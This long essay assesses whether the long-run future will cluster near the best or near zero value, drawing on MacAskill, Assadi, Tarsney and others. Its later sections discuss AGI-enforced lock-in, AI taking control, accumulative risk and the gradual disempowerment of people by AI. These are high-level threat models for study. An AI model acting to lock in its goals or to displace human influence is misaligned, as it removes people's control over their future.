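A person who cares little about moral aims might spend her first billion dollars on herself and give away anything beyond that. With a trillion dollars, she would give away 99.9%. Caring even less would only raise the amount she keeps before she starts to give. AI could make people millions or billions of times richer than they are now, so even those with a faint wish to do good might end up devoting nearly all their resources to it, and only those with no such wish would give nothing.

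Today's billionaires provide a weak test of this. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. It estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some may be saving to give more later, but most don't behave like the woman in the example, unless they will start giving only when they are much richer.

The model also assumes that selfish wants can eventually be satisfied, but some people might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect as many galaxies as they can.

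Competition for rank has the same effect even when each person's wants are limited. Suppose two people each care only about owning more galaxies than the other. If one owns ten, the other would be satisfied with eleven, but then the first would want twelve, and so on until no galaxies are left.

Even generous people may spend their resources on the wrong things. MacAskill and Assadi imagine believers who spend their share of the universe on endless temples to their god. The argument shows at most that rich people will spend their resources on whichever of their wants is hardest to satisfy, and that want might have nothing to do with what is good.

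One reader of the paper tried to defend part of the argument by saying that people who want to do whatever is best, but are unsure what that is, can pool their evidence and should reach similar conclusions. Their futures would then be similar, whether or not they were right. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for people committed to a particular cause, because someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows can share all the facts and still disagree. The theorems behind this defence also assume that people would agree if they had the same evidence, which is doubtful in ethics. And if everyone makes the same mistake about what is best, their futures will gather around that mistake instead of around the best outcome.

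Altruists might still gain control of most resources without persuading anyone. People who care about future generations as much as their own have more reason to save and invest, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. But collectors and zealots can be patient too, and the most important decisions may come before patient investors have had time to build up their wealth.

### What moral agreement would require

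Forethought describes what convergence would require to produce a near-best future if few possible futures are that good. Most people with power would have to agree on an accurate view of what is best and be motivated to act on it. They would also have to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, rather than only support causes they already like.

People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. These things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not survive once people can pursue their ultimate aims directly. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only people getting what they want would both welcome better medicine. But with enough technology, the first might create minds that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any wants to satisfy, and the second would see little value in them.

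Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People also haven't reflected on ethics for very long, so their views could still diverge, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but could be far apart after 100 miles.

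We judge past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy, by modern values that the same history produced. This makes it weaker evidence that moral views improve over time than many people think. Much of that progress also depended on people who campaigned for their own rights, but chickens can't campaign, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

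Superintelligent advisers would correct many errors of fact and logic, but people can choose their advisers and ignore their advice. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether the goals are wrong.

Forethought's main argument against expecting agreement is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the truth may be so strange that people would not want to act on it. If believing a moral truth automatically motivated them, they might refuse to learn it, just as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If believing it didn't motivate them, they could accept it and act as before.

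If there are no such facts, people's views depend on where they start and how they choose to reflect. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. No such fact would lead them to the same answer, so on a narrow view of the target, each would see the other's ideal future as mostly waste.

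Some moral disagreements might do less damage than this, because the dilemma depends on the target being very small. If mostly great futures are easier to reach, rough agreement could be enough. But even full agreement could come too late if an earlier generation had already locked in something else.

### Trade, and threats

Forethought thinks humanity is most likely to reach a mostly great future if a minority with the right values trades with people who don't share them. The minority could be small, though it would need at least about a millionth of all power.

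Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority keeps our galaxy and the minority gets the rest, the minority gives up only one of about 20 billion galaxies, and both sides get almost everything they want. People could also use the same resources to serve two goals at once, for instance by creating beings who are both blissful and wise. AI might make such deals easier by enforcing contracts and finding trades that human negotiators would miss.

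These bargains depend on the other side wanting something limited or different. If two groups worship different gods and both want as much of the universe as they can get, no temple will satisfy both. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about ten in N of the people whose wants grow in line with resources. With one altruist in a thousand people, that share is 1%. If the groups could gain nothing from trade and altruists held resources in proportion to their share of this group, the future would be worth only about 1% as much as the best one, even if all the altruists were right about what is good.

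Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

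Even a few threats, if carried out, could do enormous damage if bad things weigh more than good ones. Suppose 99% of resources produce goods worth 1 per unit, and the other 1% go to carrying out threats, which produces bads worth −50 per unit. The total is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so the threats have destroyed about half of the value. If the bads were worth −100 per unit, the total would be −0.01, slightly worse than extinction, which counts as zero.

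Forethought is fairly hopeful about trade if value has a ceiling and people can prevent such threats. If value grows in line with resources, it doubts that trade would be enough even without threats. It also isn't sure that groups with different values could agree on a stable legal system to prevent threats. Trade could also fail because a few people hold all the power, or because a majority bans what a minority values most.

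In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is 5–10% of the best future's, leaving aside the risk of vast suffering. His estimate in an earlier book was below 1%, and he raised it partly because of the case for trade.

### A ceiling on value

Near-best futures would be much easier to reach if there were a limit to how good things could get. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the best futures as a big target in this case, because many different kinds of society would hit it. One such view adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function with an upper limit:

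V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i, and f always rises but never passes its ceiling.

Suppose value is the hyperbolic tangent of total wellbeing, so that it levels off at 1 as wellbeing grows. Let one unit of wellbeing be the amount in a common-sense utopia. One unit then has a value of 0.76, two units 0.96 and three units 0.995. Filling 10²² star systems with such utopias would add only 0.005 to the value of three units. Almost any flourishing civilisation that lasted would therefore be near the best, and most of the remaining probability would be on early extinction, so the forecast would have one peak near the best and another near zero.

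Many people find a ceiling on value plausible for other reasons. Without one, a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh any certain benefit, a result philosophers call fanaticism. A ceiling limits how much anyone should give up for a tiny chance of something better.

For this argument to work, however, the ceiling cannot be so high that most flourishing civilisations fall well short of it, or so low that we may have nearly reached it already. In the example, if past and present lives already added up to three units, the whole future could add no more than 0.005 units.

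A stranger difficulty is that the value of what we do then depends on lives we can't affect, such as those of ancient peoples or distant aliens. MacAskill and Assadi add that if the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing, our contribution is small by comparison, and the curve relating wellbeing to value is almost straight over such a small range. Doubling our contribution would then nearly double its value, and a modest utopia would no longer be close to the best future.

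Whether this happens depends on the curve. Suppose humanity could add up to ten units, and f(W) = W/(1 + W), where W is total wellbeing. If nobody else exists, adding five units achieves 92% of the possible gain. If aliens already have 100 units, it achieves only 52%. With the hyperbolic tangent and the same 100 alien units, adding five units still achieves more than 99.9% of the possible gain because that curve flattens so quickly, though the possible gain would be minute.

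The most serious problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support huge numbers of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can accept this future or take a gamble that will either end everything painlessly or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. Someone who thought badness had a limit, and that the smaller hell was already close to it, would take the gamble with a much lower chance of the painless end, which most people would find horrifying.

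If value has no floor at zero, bad futures can be worth anything from zero down to the worst that physics allows. There is no reason for them to gather at any one point in that range, so the lower of the two peaks becomes a long tail. People could then do a lot of good by making a terrible future somewhat less terrible.

The asymmetry also means that even a tiny chance of the worst future can make the expected value of survival negative. If the good is limited to roughly what one star system can provide, and the bad can grow across all 10²² of them, a chance above about 1 in 10²² is enough. People who adopted bounded value to escape fanaticism would find that tiny probabilities of the worst future dominated their decisions.

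A reader of the paper doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of lives worse than death, since people in such lives could choose to end them. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. But digital minds might be unable to switch themselves off, and farm animals already have no such choice. Setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be would formally solve the problem, but it would mean accepting that, beyond some point, extra torment hardly matters.

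### If the best uses are a thousand times better

MacAskill and Assadi's third argument, which they call Extremity of the Best, is that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. They call the product of this best use "valorium", whatever it turns out to be. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever physical system produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that produces valorium everywhere has an enormously good future, and any other civilisation achieves almost nothing by comparison.

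They define the claim by ranking the likely uses of resources by efficiency, meaning moral value per unit of resources. The top group contains the uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the best. The lower group contains the uses with positive value that are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the Best is true if the top group's average efficiency is more than a thousand times the lower group's.

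The claim is about the likely uses of resources rather than all possible uses, because people don't choose arrangements of matter at random. Physics also limits how much value a unit of resources can produce, and some people will try to produce as much value per unit as they can.

Efficiencies can have a long upper tail even if the best use is far less than a thousand times as good as ordinary uses. Suppose efficiencies are lognormally distributed and the best use is at the 99.9th percentile. If a typical use differs from the median by a factor of about 3, the best use is about 14 times as good as the average of the bottom 90%. If that factor is 20, the best use is about 230 times as good. The ratio reaches 1,000 only when the factor is about 400.

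The evidence from human experience is thin. Dostoevsky wrote that the few seconds of happiness his epilepsy brought him were worth ten years of life, and perhaps all of it. If he meant this literally and the feeling lasted five seconds, it was about 60 million times as good per second as ordinary life. In a survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, people compared the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

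This suggests a long tail, but it would take about ten doublings in a row to reach a factor of a thousand. People may also be poor at putting numbers on remembered feelings, and an experience that is twice as intense isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

Research on perception, however, suggests that ever larger inputs may bring only modest increases in pleasure. Under a Weber–Fechner law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of a light's physical intensity increases its perceived brightness by the same amount. Sound and weight roughly follow the same rule, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too.

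Both kinds of evidence could be right, because pleasure might grow slowly within one kind of experience while some kinds are vastly better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but both could be thousands of times better than eating ice cream.

Gambles are another way to test the claim. Suppose you could choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years of neutral experience. If you prefer the guarantee, you treat the best possible experience as less than a thousand times as good as the best you have known. MacAskill and Assadi think most people would either prefer the guarantee or be unsure. But nobody can imagine an experience far better than any they have had.

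Evolution may also have given people a misleading sample of how good and bad experiences can be. A few seconds can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but nothing can help it nearly as much in so short a time. This may be why humans can feel terrible pain much more easily than intense joy. Beings designed differently might feel joys as good as our worst agonies are bad.

On other moral views there is even less evidence. If the appreciation of beauty is good in itself, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi therefore take no position on whether Extremity of the Best is true. They also think Dichotomy wouldn't follow from it, since groups with different aims might divide the universe between them.

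### Which argument supports which peak

| Argument | Peak near the best | Peak near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Aim at the good or miss it | Only if those who aim at it reach the same, correct answer | Yes, if the by-products of other aims are worth almost nothing |
| Convergence, including quasilinear preferences | Yes, if people share accurate values and act on them | Only from extinction and from civilisations that fail to converge |
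| Ceiling on value | Yes, for most flourishing civilisations | From extinction, but with a tail of futures below zero |
| Extremity of the Best | Only if someone puts nearly everything to the best use | Yes, for almost every other civilisation |

A ceiling on value would explain the peak near the best, and Extremity of the Best would explain the peak near zero, but the two can't simply be combined, because the ceiling removes the lower peak. If one star system of utopia is enough to approach the ceiling, a civilisation with 10²² star systems would approach it even if it used them a thousand times less efficiently than it could.

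Combining Extremity of the Best with convergence is more promising. A good share of civilisations would have to agree on the best use of resources and devote nearly everything to it, while the rest produced almost nothing of value. But the more the best use exceeds similar uses in value, the more exactly people have to agree on it, so evidence for the peak near zero often makes the peak near the best less likely. Someone who is very confident in convergence does not need Extremity of the Best, because the chance of extinction already puts some probability on a future with zero value. Their forecast would have two peaks if extinction were a substantial risk and almost every surviving civilisation put its resources to the best use.

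## Arguments that outcomes spread over a continuous range

For the future to end up near the best or near zero, a civilisation has to use nearly all its resources in one kind of way. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that this may never happen, because groups with different values could each control a part of space. If value grows in proportion to resources, the value of the whole future is then

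V = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ,

where s₁ is the first group's share of all resources, q₁ is the value it gets from each unit as a fraction of what the best use would give, and so on for the other groups.

Suppose Extremity of the Best is true, so that q is 1 for groups that put everything to the best use and almost 0 for everyone else. V is then the combined share of space held by the groups that chose the best use. If they hold 30% of space, the future is worth about 0.30. V can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even though q is close to 0 or equal to 1 for each group. V can also fall between the extremes if most societies converge on something near the best and a few never do.

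People can also split their own budgets between themselves, good causes and mistaken causes. If one group holds 40% of resources and puts half of its share to the best use, while another holds 60% and puts a tenth of its share to the best use, then 20% + 6% = 26% of all resources go to the best use.

One reader of the paper thought the best use of resources was very likely far better than most others, and that people would need a thorough process of moral reflection to find it. If that process guided only a fraction of humanity's resources, humanity could still achieve about that fraction of the possible value. The reader expected a future without such reflection to be worth little more than zero.

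If value has a ceiling, a modest share of space might be enough to get close to it, but only if the other groups produce nothing bad. If they produce bad things and badness has no matching limit, MacAskill and Assadi think the total could be anything from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible.

Division also conflicts with the last clause of Dichotomy, which says that no action can move outcomes out of the two clusters. Someone who helps the groups with better values get 31% of space instead of 30% adds 0.01 to the value of the future.

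### Why star systems may be easier to defend than to attack

A division of space lasts only if strong groups can't take territory from weak ones. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that fully developed technology would lead to "defence dominance", meaning that a group holding a star system could defend it even against an attacker with far more resources.

Distance makes it hard to aim. An attacker five light-years away sees its target as it was five years earlier. A missile travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 50 years to arrive, so the information used to aim it will be 55 years out of date by the time it hits. If a space habitat changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of that period, it would end up 1.7 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it, over four times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Planets are easier to hit because their orbits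 are predictable, and a missile could correct its course as it approached.

Defenders can also surround themselves with clouds of dust. If a spacecraft is travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, each milligram of dust hits it with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. An attacker could slow down first, but that takes fuel and gives the defenders more time to respond. Finally, the defenders can threaten to destroy the system's resources if anyone attacks. This would deter an attacker who wants the resources, though not one who only wants the defenders gone.

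The defenders' advantage would have to be very large. Suppose an alliance with 90 star systems attacks a group with ten. The alliance is only nine times as strong overall, but if it sends everything against one system at a time and the other nine can't help soon enough, it outnumbers the defenders 90 to 1 in each battle. Defence dominance is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong because nobody can test claims about weapons that don't exist yet.

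### Could many small groups average out?

Another reader thought that the division of space might support Dichotomy. If space is divided among a vast number of independent groups, their choices average out, as those of the ten blocs did. Every surviving civilisation then has about the same total value, so the only large difference left is between survival and extinction.

The calculation supports the reader's view if the groups are equal and independent. If each group's q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, V averages 0.5, and the table shows how far V typically is from 0.5.

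| How space is divided | Typical distance of V from 0.5 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 10 equal, independent groups | 0.09 |
| 10,000 equal, independent groups | 0.003 |
| One group with half of space, 1,000 independent groups with equal parts of the rest | 0.14 |
| A vast number of equal groups whose choices have a correlation of 0.1 | 0.09 |

With 10,000 equal groups and a 20% risk of extinction, the forecast is strongly bimodal, with one peak at 0 and a very narrow one at 0.5, but the upper peak is far from the best future.

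But one large group, or a slight tendency for groups to make the same mistakes, is enough to undo most of the averaging. If the correlation between groups' choices is 0.1, a million groups produce a range of outcomes no narrower than ten independent groups would. The choices of groups that share a planet of origin, a history and perhaps the same AI advisers are likely to be at least that correlated.

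The calculation also assumes that we know what the average group will do. If we can't tell whether the average q is 0.01, 0.2 or 0.7, the forecast is spread out even if each possible world would settle at one precise value. The reader's argument is stronger as a point about influence, because nobody can do much to change the average of 10,000 independent groups.

### Could one group win before the division?

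One group can also come to hold nearly all the power before anyone divides up space. In the model of two rivals, this happened through luck alone, and a lasting difference in growth rates makes it happen sooner. If two groups start with equal resources and one grows five percentage points a year faster, it has 73% of their combined resources after 20 years, 92% after 50 and 99% after 100.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on when the division becomes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi expect that space settlement could begin soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything human minds can. They suggest that groups might get territory roughly in proportion to their power at that time. In the example, a division after 20 years would preserve a 73 to 27 split indefinitely, while one after a century would leave the smaller group with almost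 nothing. Rivals could prevent such a lopsided division by agreeing on shares in advance, as long as the agreement still binds the stronger side when settlement begins.

Even a single winner would not make the outcome extreme by itself, as the example of the dictator showed.

### Uncertainty fills in the middle

Someone who can't decide between the bimodal and graded views should combine them, and the combined forecast is usually graded. Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to two distributions. In one, the future is worth either 0 or 1, with a 50% chance of each. In the other, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The combined forecast gives a 25% chance of exactly 0, a 25% chance of exactly 1, and a 50% chance of a value in between.

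This forecast still has a spike at each end, but only 60% of its probability lies within 0.1 of either end, well below the roughly 81% at which Dichotomy began. A forecaster mixing these two distributions would need about 76% credence in the two-point one to reach 81%.

MacAskill and Assadi warn that this simple argument is too quick, because the two views may differ on how much is at stake. Suppose the best future would be ten times as good if the two-point view is true as if the graded view is true. On a common scale from 0 to 1, all the outcomes of the graded view then fall between 0 and 0.1, which leaves the middle of the range empty again.

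| Best future on the two-point view, compared with the graded view | Within 0.1 of zero | In between | Within 0.1 of the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth as good | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Equally good | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 times as good | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 times as good | 75% | 0% | 25% |

If the two views disagree only about facts, such as whether groups will divide space among themselves, the same moral theory applies to both, and there is usually no reason to think the best future would be better on one view than on the other. The problem arises when they disagree about what is valuable. MacAskill and Assadi therefore re-examine the three main arguments for Dichotomy and ask, for each one, whether the stakes would be higher if it were true.

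**Convergence.** MacAskill and Assadi argue that societies could fail to converge on the good even if there are moral facts, because people could fail to act on them, for instance by binding themselves in advance to their original plans. A reader of the paper also rejected the idea that things matter less if there are no moral facts. Many philosophers who deny that there are independent moral facts still think we should help the poor, and would add that we should do so even if we didn't care about them.

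**A ceiling on value.** To compare a theory that has a ceiling with one that doesn't, we need a common unit. One method treats the difference between the best possible outcome and an outcome of zero value as equal on both theories. Another does the same with some small, fixed difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe today. MacAskill and Assadi try five such methods, and none makes the best future more valuable on the theory with the ceiling than on the one without.

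**Extremity of the Best.** This is the difficult case. Suppose two theories agree on the value of an ordinary use of resources, but the best use is ten times as good as that on the first theory and a thousand times as good on the second. The best future is then 100 times as good on the second theory as on the first, a far larger difference than is needed to remove middling outcomes from the forecast.

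MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning also applies to factors much larger than a thousand. Suppose someone gives 60% credence to a factor of 10, 30% to a factor of 1,000, 9% to a factor of 100,000 and 1% to a factor of 10 billion. These possibilities contribute 6, 300, 9,000 and 100 million to the expected factor, so the least likely one makes up almost all of the total. Adding even larger factors could make the total grow without limit, as in the St Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite because the prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. A method that always lets the most extreme theory determine the result probably gives such theories too much weight. Even if Extremity of the Best is true, groups might still divide space among themselves.

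### How a middling state could become permanent

A graded range of outcomes matters for the long-run future only if the differences last. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they describe two ways it could happen. Space could be divided up under defence dominance, or AGI could enforce an institution, for which they draw on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

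Human institutions change partly because the people who run them die, and their successors understand the founders' aims differently. An AI system that enforces a constitution could avoid this by storing exact copies of itself in many places and reloading an early version to check whether later ones had drifted from the original goals.

Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies of its founding goals, and each has a 1% chance of corruption in any year. Every year, it restores all the copies to match the majority. The goals are lost only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 2.3 billion years. This assumes the copies fail independently. A flaw they all shared, or an enemy who could reach all of them, would defeat the system.

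This process would work for good or bad goals. It would preserve a rule that gave 30% of space to one group just as well as it would preserve a tyranny or a utopia. Temporary power could also become permanent in this way. In one example from MacAskill and Assadi, a dictator secures ten years in office, uses them to find a way to stay for another 20, and gets AGI before those 20 years run out.

Some people who take lock-in seriously are unsure about it. The blog series "The Most Important Century" relies on the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, by the same writer, names lock-in as one of the series' weakest points and calls the series' discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

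A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's paper gave more specific reasons for doubt. An AGI would keep learning about the world, which could change what its concepts mean. For example, a rule to protect "persons" might come to cover very different beings as new kinds of mind appeared, even if its wording stayed the same. The reader also argued that rational agents sometimes have reasons to act at random, and that a random action might eventually release a society from its lock-in.

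Small chances of escape add up over such long periods. If a locked-in society had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping each century, it would have an even chance of escaping within about 690,000 years. That is more than a hundred times as long as recorded history, but very short compared with the lifetime of the stars.

### The view that almost everything washes out

Some people go further and expect every change except extinction to fade. They think dictatorships, world wars and today's reforms would all leave no trace in the very long run. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney built a model to test doubts of this kind, which he calls persistence scepticism.

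Someone makes a lasting improvement only if the better state persists after they bring it about and the worse state would have persisted without them. A law that protects digital minds achieves little in the long run if a later government repeals it, or if everyone would have adopted the same law 50 years later anyway. Tarsney calls both kinds of event nullifying, because after either one the state of the world no longer depends on what the reformers did.

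His model starts 1,000 years from now, and the expected value of an attempt to make a lasting difference is

EV = p × ∫ [v_E + v_S · n(t)] · e^(−rt) dt.

Here p is how much the attempt raises the probability that the world begins this period in the better state. The difference between the two states is worth v_E a year on Earth and v_S a year around each star other than the Sun, and n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by time t. The key parameter is r, the average number of nullifying events a year. The last factor, e^(−rt), is the probability that none has happened by time t.

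If people never leave Earth and nothing else ends the period, the integral is v_E/r, so the difference counts for about 1/r years. That is 100 years if r is 0.01 and a million years if r is 0.000001. If people spread through the galaxy at a steady speed, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, so the value from space is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴. Halving r makes the attempt about 16 times as valuable.

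Tarsney applies the model to a choice between two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent existential catastrophes would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, which he considers a very pessimistic estimate. He assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and, in the more modest of two scenarios, that an average star supports 300 million people. According to a footnote in the published version, preventing catastrophes is the better choice if r is below about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years.

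That threshold doesn't depend much on how large the difference is. If the difference in value between the better and worse states were only a tenth as large, as it might be for a moderate improvement in institutions, r would have to be below about 0.00008, or one event in 13,000 years. The society with a 1 in 10,000 chance of escape per century has an r of 0.000001, so even a fairly imperfect lock-in could last long enough to matter.

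No one knows the real value of r. Tarsney cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity a 50% chance of not surviving the next century. If that level of danger continued forever, r would be about 0.007, over 50 times too high. But suppose someone is 99% sure that r is 0.007 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 0.00001. The expected value of preventing catastrophes is then over 300 times that of the health programmes, and practically all of it comes from the 1% chance. Tarsney calls his conclusions mixed for this reason. In a talk on the paper, he described the case for focusing on the far future as mostly robust in his model, but said it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

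In the model, the value of preventing extinction also ends at the first nullifying event, which could be a later extinction or the rise of another civilisation in our place. The model therefore doesn't support the idea that only extinction has lasting effects. Showing that only extinction matters would require showing that r is much lower for survival than for values, institutions or shares of space, but an AGI-enforced institution could make r very low for its own rules.

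If the effects of everything except extinction eventually faded, surviving civilisations would all have similar average value in the long run, as in the threshold model with large shocks. The forecast would then have two peaks, one at extinction and one at that average, which might be far below the best feasible future.

In a milder form of persistence scepticism, some differences would last but nobody can predict which ones. This would limit what people can deliberately achieve, but the possible futures could still cover a continuous range.

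### Would most lock-ins count as catastrophes?

One reader found Dichotomy too strong but defended a weaker claim. Many things could become permanent and take us away from the best outcomes, and the reader thought most of them would leave a world less than 10% as good as it would have been without the lock-in. A loss that large counts as an existential catastrophe, so on this view moderately harmful lock-ins would be rare. The reader allowed for exceptions, such as a universe divided evenly between a good civilisation and a wasteful one.

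Whether this claim is right depends on how lock-ins reduce value. If value is the product of several factors, a lock-in that sets one factor to zero destroys all the value, while one that sets a factor to 0.5 leaves half. If a lock-in reduces value by dividing up space, it leaves less than 10% only when people with good aims get less than a tenth of the resources they would otherwise have used well. The claim is therefore plausible for permanent tyrannies and AI systems with alien aims, but less so for treaties and constitutions, which usually have to satisfy several parties. The reader did not offer evidence about which kind of lock-in is more common.

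The reader's test also compares a lock-in with what would have happened otherwise, not with the best feasible future. If a future without lock-in would achieve only 5–10% of the best feasible value, which is what MacAskill expects on average, a lock-in would have to bring the value below 0.5–1% of the best to count as a catastrophe. Many lock-ins in Dichotomy's lower cluster would then be only moderate losses.

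### AI as a normal technology

Another reason people expect moderate outcomes is that they expect AI to change the world slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to a summary on an Aalborg University course page, they compare AI to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades, and argue that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

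Narayanan bases this on the theory of how innovations spread in *AI as Normal Technology*, a later set of slides drawn from the essay and a book he is writing with Kapoor. Researchers first invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early users try these products, for instance by making simple apps. Finally, people adapt what they do to the technology, perhaps until everyone has software made for their own needs. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, because tests of a model don't show whether a product based on it is useful. Epoch AI's finding that the highest-scoring models still fell short of what it expects from an employee is consistent with this view.

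A simple model shows why the speed of adoption could matter. Suppose a new technology causes 100 points of harm, and society repairs a fifth of the unrepaired harm each year. If adoption takes 40 years, unrepaired harm never rises above 12.5 points. If it takes five years, unrepaired harm reaches 67 points. The technology and the institutions are the same in both cases, but slow adoption keeps the damage at a level society can cope with.

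*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply by oliviahelens, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. The reply accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it disputes that gradual effects would make AI a normal technology, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

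METR estimated that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This suggests that new methods could arrive faster while adoption stays slow, but it doesn't settle this dispute, because research inside an AI company can speed up long before hospitals and governments change how they work. The main challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that AI might also take over the work of adoption, by building products, testing them and reorganising the firms that use them.

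### Slow routes to an extreme outcome

Even if adoption stays slow, the reassuring result depends on society repairing harm at a steady rate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how that repair could fail. Most writers on existential risk imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. Kasirzadeh adds accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

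In the repair model, suppose harm arrives at 2.5 points a year indefinitely, and the ability to repair it declines as harm builds up, because distrust and crises make it harder for people to cooperate. The repair rate is 20% with no outstanding harm and falls steadily to zero at 40 points.

| Year | Harm if the repair rate stays at 20% | Harm if the repair rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.2 | 13.5 |
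| 20 | 12.4 | 19.3 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 24.6 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 32.9 |
| 45 | 12.5 | 41.9 |

For years in the middle of this process, harm rises by only about half a point a year, and people might reasonably think they were coping. If new harm arrived at 1.5 points a year instead, the total would level off at 10 points, even with the falling repair rate. Slower change can therefore prevent a collapse, but only if it is slow enough.

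Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, and people can no longer tell real messages from fake ones. Attackers use networks of household devices to launch cyberattacks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens closely, and people censor themselves. None of these problems alone threatens humanity's existence. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and riots follow. People who trust neither their governments nor each other can't organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

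One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies are far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local problem can quickly become global, but weaker evidence of permanent collapse, since most economies recovered within a few years and the same connections helped people share vaccines and research. The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is.

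Jan Kulveit and co-authors describe another route, which doesn't require a collapse, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's participation. If AI replaces that participation, people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power.

In the economy, companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. A company that replaces its workers with AI may beat its competitors, which pushes them to do the same. As wages shrink, people lose power as consumers, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

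People have always created and spread culture, so practices that badly harmed their followers tended to be at a disadvantage. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and increasingly choose what spreads, ideas can succeed without being good for anyone. People who rely on AI for company and advice may also become less willing to limit it.

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, which gives citizens some power even between elections. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its police and administration would depend on its citizens much less. It could let their rights weaken without losing much, and citizens would then find it harder to demand them back.

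Each of these loops can strengthen the others. Economic power buys political influence and shapes culture, and cultural change affects which laws people support. These links can matter more than any single loop. Suppose 80% of any loss of influence in one area remains a year later, so a loss confined to that area fades. But each loss also causes a loss 15% as large in each of the other two areas. If people lose influence equally in all three, the loss in each is multiplied every year by 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.10, and doubles in about seven years. A regulator who studied only the economy would wrongly conclude that losses correct themselves. If the links were 5% instead of 15%, the multiplier would be 0.90 and the losses would fade.

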